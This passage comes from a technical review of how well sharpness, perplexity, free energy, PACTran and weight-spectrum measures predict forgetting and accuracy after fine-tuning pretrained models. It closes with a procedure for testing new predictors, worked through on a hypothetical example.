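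They also examined a claim that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their experiments, the updates appeared sparse because the bfloat16 number format rounded small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. A count of changed weights can therefore depend on the number format and be a poor predictor of forgetting.

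### Why less forgetting does not mean better accuracy on the new task

The case for flatness as a predictor is stronger for forgetting than for new-task accuracy because the two depend on different losses. After pre-training, the checkpoint is close to a minimum of the pre-training loss, so most large changes to the weights raise that loss, and its curvature describes how quickly. The same checkpoint is usually far from a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, so fine-tuning has to move the weights to succeed. Low curvature in the pre-training loss does not show where to move them or how well the fine-tuned model will work on new examples.

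Watts et al. and Rofin et al. also match the models they compare by loss on the new task. A measure can separate such models perfectly without predicting which run will learn the new task best.

Kalra and colleagues found that OLMo-2 7B learned mathematics best under different training settings from those that best preserved its general knowledge. They trained it on a billion tokens of mathematics and general pre-training text, in varying proportions and at several learning rates. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was typically highest with little general text and a high learning rate, where the steps were large enough to raise the pre-training loss. Accuracy on the broader benchmark MMLU held up best with smaller steps that did not raise that loss. A mixture with 60% general text and a learning rate of 0.00003 gave a good balance between the two.

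Their relative critical sharpness had suggested a similar mixture, with about 70% general text. This measure is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a fine-tuning step raises the pre-training loss. It is useful for prediction because it can be measured at the checkpoint, without fine-tuning. But it depends on the gradient, which the quadratic estimate leaves out. For a small step, it equals the curvature along the step divided by how steeply the pre-training loss falls in that direction. Adding general text can therefore lower the measure by making the step point more steeply downhill, even if the loss is no flatter.

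Flatness can help with the new task indirectly if a developer limits forgetting. Under the quadratic estimate, the weights can move at most √(2F/κ) for a permitted rise F. If F is 0.1, this limit is 0.14 for a curvature of 10 and 0.20 for a curvature of 5. The flatter checkpoint can move 41% further, which may let it learn more. If the developer doesn't limit forgetting, flatness gives no such advantage, because the sharper checkpoint can move just as far.

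Forgetting can also lower accuracy on the new task when that task relies on old abilities. This may be why the most heavily pre-trained OLMo-1B checkpoint did worse on AlpacaEval as well as on general benchmarks, since following instructions requires knowledge from pre-training. In the image experiment, the new skill kept improving despite greater forgetting. How a sharper checkpoint affects accuracy on the new task may therefore depend on how much that task relies on what the model forgets.

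## What predicts fine-tuned accuracy better, and how should a new measure be tested?

A short test on a related task has worked better than pre-training loss for choosing between checkpoints. Labelled validation examples are usually a better guide than sharpness, weight norm or distance when choosing between finished runs. Sharpness has worked best as one term in PACTran, a score that rates a checkpoint using a few labelled examples of the new task.

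### Perplexity and few-shot scores

Zeng and colleagues made their 50 language models by continuing the pre-training of a single model on 100 billion tokens. They varied the mixture of text, the filtering and the training objective. Some models learned to predict the next token as usual, while others learned to restore deleted stretches of text, an objective called span corruption. They then fine-tuned every model on commonsense reasoning, on answering questions with the help of retrieved documents, and on answering questions from memory. The table gives the share of pairs that each predictor ordered wrongly, averaged over 20 random splits of the models:

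| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 69% | 63% | 67% |
| Score on questions with documents, five examples in the prompt | 31% | 28% | 32% |
| Learned comparison | 25% | 27% | 25% |

Perplexity did worse than chance at predicting which of two models would be more accurate after fine-tuning. A likely reason is that it favours models trained to predict the next token, whereas earlier work cited by Zeng and colleagues found that span corruption prepares a model better for fine-tuning. Choosing the model with the higher perplexity would have been right for 63–69% of pairs, but there is no reason to expect this among models that share a training objective.

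The learned comparison is a classifier built from decision trees. For each pair of models, it takes two kinds of perplexity and three few-shot scores, along with their differences and products. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs from 30 models and tested it on pairs from the other 20. Its accuracy was close to chance on the fifth of pairs with the most similar results and about 90% on the fifth with the largest differences. The best model was always among its top seven or eight, so it is more useful for shortlisting models than for picking a winner. Zeng and colleagues did not try adding sharpness or a norm.

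Loss on general text also predicted accuracy poorly in later work on finished models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Loss on web text had a mean rank correlation of 0.36 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.81 for a learned combination of statistics on how well each model predicted the tokens of solutions written by stronger models. Patel and colleagues did not train the models further, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

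### Free energy

A checkpoint may also be a good starting point because many of the weights near it do well on the new task. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, measure this with the free energy

F = −ln ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral covers the weights near the checkpoint, n is the number of examples, L is the average loss and φ is a weighting chosen in advance. The exponential is tiny wherever the loss is much larger than 1/n, so F is low when a large volume of nearby weights has a low loss. For large n, it is approximately

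n × (lowest nearby loss) + λ ln n.

The local learning coefficient λ is roughly half the number of directions in which the loss rises. It is ½ for the two-weight network, where the loss rises in one direction and stays flat in the other. Suppose checkpoint A has a lowest nearby loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50, while checkpoint B has a loss of 0.55 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, their free energies are 845 and 757, and the lower value favours B. With 10,000 examples they are 5,461 and 5,776, which favours A. Simplicity, meaning a low λ, therefore counts for more when the fine-tuning dataset is small.

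Rescaling still affects the result. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves λ at ½ but makes the low-loss valley about seven times narrower, which raises F by about 2. Munn and Wei acknowledge this and reply that common networks contain normalisation or use weight decay, either of which breaks the symmetry. But normalisation creates rescalings of its own, as Andriushchenko and colleagues showed for ResNets.

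Developers often don't know the later task in advance, so Munn and Wei estimate free energy from the pre-training data. They prove that free energy on the pre-training data bounds free energy on the new task, provided that the pre-training data cover every kind of example in the new task. Pre-training on horses and fine-tuning on cars would break this condition.

They pre-trained 85 copies of ResNet-18 on 64 classes of small images and fine-tuned them on 20 other classes. Free energy had a correlation of −0.82 with accuracy on all 20 classes, and −0.89 with accuracy on tasks with only 25 training images. The better of the two other measures, which captures how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input, had correlations of −0.77 and −0.44. They did not include the Hessian trace or the weight norm in the comparison.

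The 85 checkpoints come from only 17 combinations of settings with five random seeds each. Munn and Wei varied only learning rate, batch size and momentum, which may amount to a single test, as Andriushchenko and colleagues warned. Fine-tuning lasted just 100 steps, and the pre-trained weights had a much lower learning rate than the new output layer. Computation is another obstacle. Each estimate took 3,000 sampling steps of 2,048 images, 480 times as many images as the network processed in fine-tuning on the 20 classes. Munn and Wei say the calculation remains challenging for models with tens of billions of weights.

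### PACTran

In 2022, Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *PACTran*, turned a PAC-Bayes bound into a score for checkpoints. They freeze the features, fit a new output layer to a few labelled examples of the new task and apply the bound to that layer alone. In the version with Gaussian noise, the score is

L(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2β) + (ks²/(2β)) ln(1 + β tr(H)/k).

Here θ is the list of the output layer's k weights, L is the training loss, H is its Hessian with respect to θ, s² is the variance of the prior and β sets the strength of the regularisation. The three terms measure loss, weight norm and sharpness, and a lower total is better. With ten classes, ten examples per class, 2,048 features and the paper's fixed settings, a trace of 20 adds 0.34 to the score and a trace of 40 adds 0.54.

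Ding and colleagues ranked 16 ResNet-50 checkpoints, pre-trained on ImageNet by very different methods, for nine image tasks. The table gives Kendall's coefficient between each score and the test error after fine-tuning, with an average of ten labelled examples per class:

| Score | 100 or more classes | 10–99 classes | 2–9 classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and norm only | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
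| Loss, norm and sharpness | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Error on a held-out half of the examples | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Adding sharpness raised the average from 0.17 to 0.64, the clearest success for a sharpness term in predicting fine-tuned accuracy. However, this is the sharpness of a small linear classifier on the new task, not of the whole checkpoint. With thousands of weights and a few dozen examples, such a classifier can fit almost any features, so its training loss is not very informative and a complexity penalty can add a lot.

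The advantage was smaller in a second test, on 108 checkpoints of models that answer questions about images. With 200 labelled examples, the coefficients were 0.58 for the full score, 0.42 for the score without sharpness and 0.53 for the held-out half. Among checkpoints with the same pre-training data, they fell to 0.39, 0.21 and 0.36. Differences in pre-training data are easier to detect than differences in model size or training settings.

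### The spectrum of the weights

Some measures need no data. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 measures on transformers. Several describe the spectrum of each weight matrix W, meaning the eigenvalues of WᵀW. After training, a few eigenvalues are often far larger than the rest. One measure is the exponent α of a curve proportional to x^(−α), fitted to the upper tail of the eigenvalue distribution. About 10% of the tail's eigenvalues are more than ten times the value at which the tail begins if α = 2, but only about 0.1% are if α = 4. The theory behind this measure is that training builds the correlations in the data into the weights and so makes the tail heavier, which means a lower α should indicate a better model.

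Yang and colleagues trained 360 translation models with different amounts of data, learning rates, widths and depths. During a run, the spectral measures mostly followed translation quality. Norms and the distance from the random starting weights followed the generalisation gap, and tended to rank quality in the wrong order. This can happen because the weights grow, the translations improve and the gap widens at the same time. Including runs with very high learning rates could reverse the overall trend of the spectral measures, even though the trend within groups was correct.

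On 51 public pre-trained models, the spectral measures generally did better than norms, but none had a particularly strong correlation. The test also assumed that larger models in a family should rank higher, so counting the weights would have given a perfect score. There is even less evidence on fine-tuning. In one experiment with RoBERTa on MNLI, α changed in the expected direction with the amount of training data, but a developer already knows that amount.

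No later study seems to have compared free energy, PACTran and weight spectra on the same checkpoints. The results below come from different networks and outcomes, so they do not show which predictor is best:

| Predictor | What it needs | Networks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace (Yano and colleagues) | Pre-training or fine-tuning data | 7 language models | Correlation of −0.71 with the final score |
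| Few-shot score (Zeng and colleagues) | Benchmark questions with answers | 50 language models | 68–72% of pairs correct |
| Learned comparison (Zeng and colleagues) | Five scores per model and about 30 models already fine-tuned | The same 50 | 73–75% of pairs correct |
| Free energy (Munn and Wei) | Pre-training data and a long sampling run | 85 image networks | Correlations of −0.82 and −0.89 with accuracy |
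| PACTran (Ding and colleagues) | At least 20 labelled examples of the new task | 16 image networks | Kendall's coefficient of 0.64, or 82% of pairs |
| Weight spectrum (Yang and colleagues) | The weights alone | 51 language models | Weak |

### Choosing among runs from one checkpoint

Once fine-tuning has finished, a developer can test each network on held-out examples. Suppose two networks have accuracies of 90% and 91%, and on 6% of examples one is right and the other is wrong. On n examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.245/√n, so a one-point difference is twice its standard error when n is about 2,400. Labelling that many examples may be expensive, but the test takes only 2,400 forward passes per network. Measuring average-case sharpness for one CLIP network, with 2,048 images and 100 perturbations, takes about 205,000. The loss on the held-out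 examples is also useful, and O'Neill and colleagues found it a better guide to quality than the Fisher trace.

Validation is unreliable with very few labels. In the PACTran experiment, tasks with two to nine classes had at most 60 labelled examples, and a score based on holding out half of them was barely better than chance. Validation also overstates the accuracy of a run chosen as the best of many. If 20 equally good runs had independent errors of 1.5 points, the best-scoring one would appear about 2.8 points better than it is. The developer needs separate test data to estimate the chosen run's accuracy.

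Under distribution shift, a large validation set can mislead because it contains the wrong kind of example. Testing the BERT copies on any number of ordinary sentences would not have separated them, although their scores on one group of HANS examples were up to 50 points apart. Thirty labelled HANS examples would have distinguished the best copy from the worst, because each score would have had a standard error of at most 9 points. Sharpness cannot replace those labels, since the flatter CLIP networks tended to do worse on shifted images.

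Validation also comes too late to save the compute spent on a bad run. Luo and colleagues address this with their 100-step probe, using more than 1,300 LoRA runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 370 runs held out from training, the typical error of the predicted benchmark score was 1.47 points, and 95% of predictions were within 3 points. If the errors for two runs are independent, the predictor would correctly order runs one point apart about 68% of the time. The predictor is accurate enough to reject clear failures but not to find the best run.

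Luo and colleagues kept both distance travelled and flatness when they cut more than 50 candidate features to 24, so these two probably carry some information that the other features lack. However, the predictor needs many past runs. The 930 or so training runs would take about 2,800 GPU-hours at three GPU-hours each, as in the paper's example. With the savings in that example, a developer with no past runs would have to screen about 2,500 candidates to save that much compute.

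### A test for a new measure

The failures described so far suggest a procedure for testing any proposed measure:

1. **Fix the outcome.** Choose between test error, error on shifted data and forgetting before looking at the results. A measure that tracks the generalisation gap can rank test error backwards, as the norms did for Yang and colleagues.
2. **Fix the loss surface, or control for size.** Use one architecture, one set of examples and one perturbation radius. If the checkpoints differ in size, compare only those of equal size or compute a partial correlation.
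3. **Match the training loss.** Otherwise the measure may only reflect how closely each run fitted its data.
4. **Vary one setting at a time.** Compute the coefficient separately for runs that differ only in learning rate, only in batch size, and so on.
5. **Report the worst setting as well as the average.** An average can hide a setting in which the measure is always wrong, as Dziugaite and colleagues warned.
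6. **Compare the measure with validation loss and with the learning rate alone.** A measure that does no better than these is of little use for choosing a run.
7. **Confirm the result on checkpoints that played no part in designing the measure.** When Patel and colleagues chose the best of their 80 statistics using every benchmark, it had a correlation of 0.62. When they chose it without the benchmarks under test, the correlation was 0.54.

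Suppose a developer proposes a new version of sharpness as a predictor of test error. The developer fine-tunes one checkpoint with three learning rates and three batch sizes, and measures sharpness on the same 2,000 training examples each time. After three passes through the data, the measure orders 31 of the 36 pairs of runs correctly, a coefficient of 0.72. But the runs with higher learning rates also have lower training losses. The developer therefore compares saved copies that had all reached a training loss of 0.20, averaging each result over five seeds:

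| Learning rate | Batch size | Sharpness | Validation loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16 | 50 | 0.41 | 11.9% |
| 0.00001 | 32 | 60 | 0.40 | 11.4% |
| 0.00001 | 64 | 55 | 0.38 | 11.0% |
| 0.00002 | 16 | 30 | 0.37 | 10.8% |
| 0.00002 | 32 | 35 | 0.35 | 10.4% |
| 0.00002 | 64 | 40 | 0.36 | 10.1% |
| 0.00004 | 16 | 10 | 0.34 | 9.9% |
| 0.00004 | 32 | 15 | 0.32 | 9.5% |
| 0.00004 | 64 | 20 | 0.33 | 9.2% |

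The measure now orders 28 pairs correctly, and its coefficient falls to 0.56. Separating the two settings shows where it fails:

| Predictor | All pairs | Only learning rate varies | Only batch size varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.78 |
| Learning rate alone | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Validation loss | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

When only the batch size varies, sharpness orders one of the nine pairs correctly. A random ordering would do that badly about 3% of the time. The average score for sharpness over the two settings is 0.11, and its worst is −0.78. The learning rate alone does better overall because it orders the same 27 pairs correctly and makes no prediction for the other nine, but validation loss does best.

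The developer might then try ten perturbation radii and find one that raises the batch-size coefficient to 0.56, matching validation loss. If the coefficient is only 0.11 on three new checkpoints with that radius fixed, most of the apparent improvement came from searching through the radii, and the developer should keep choosing runs by validation loss.
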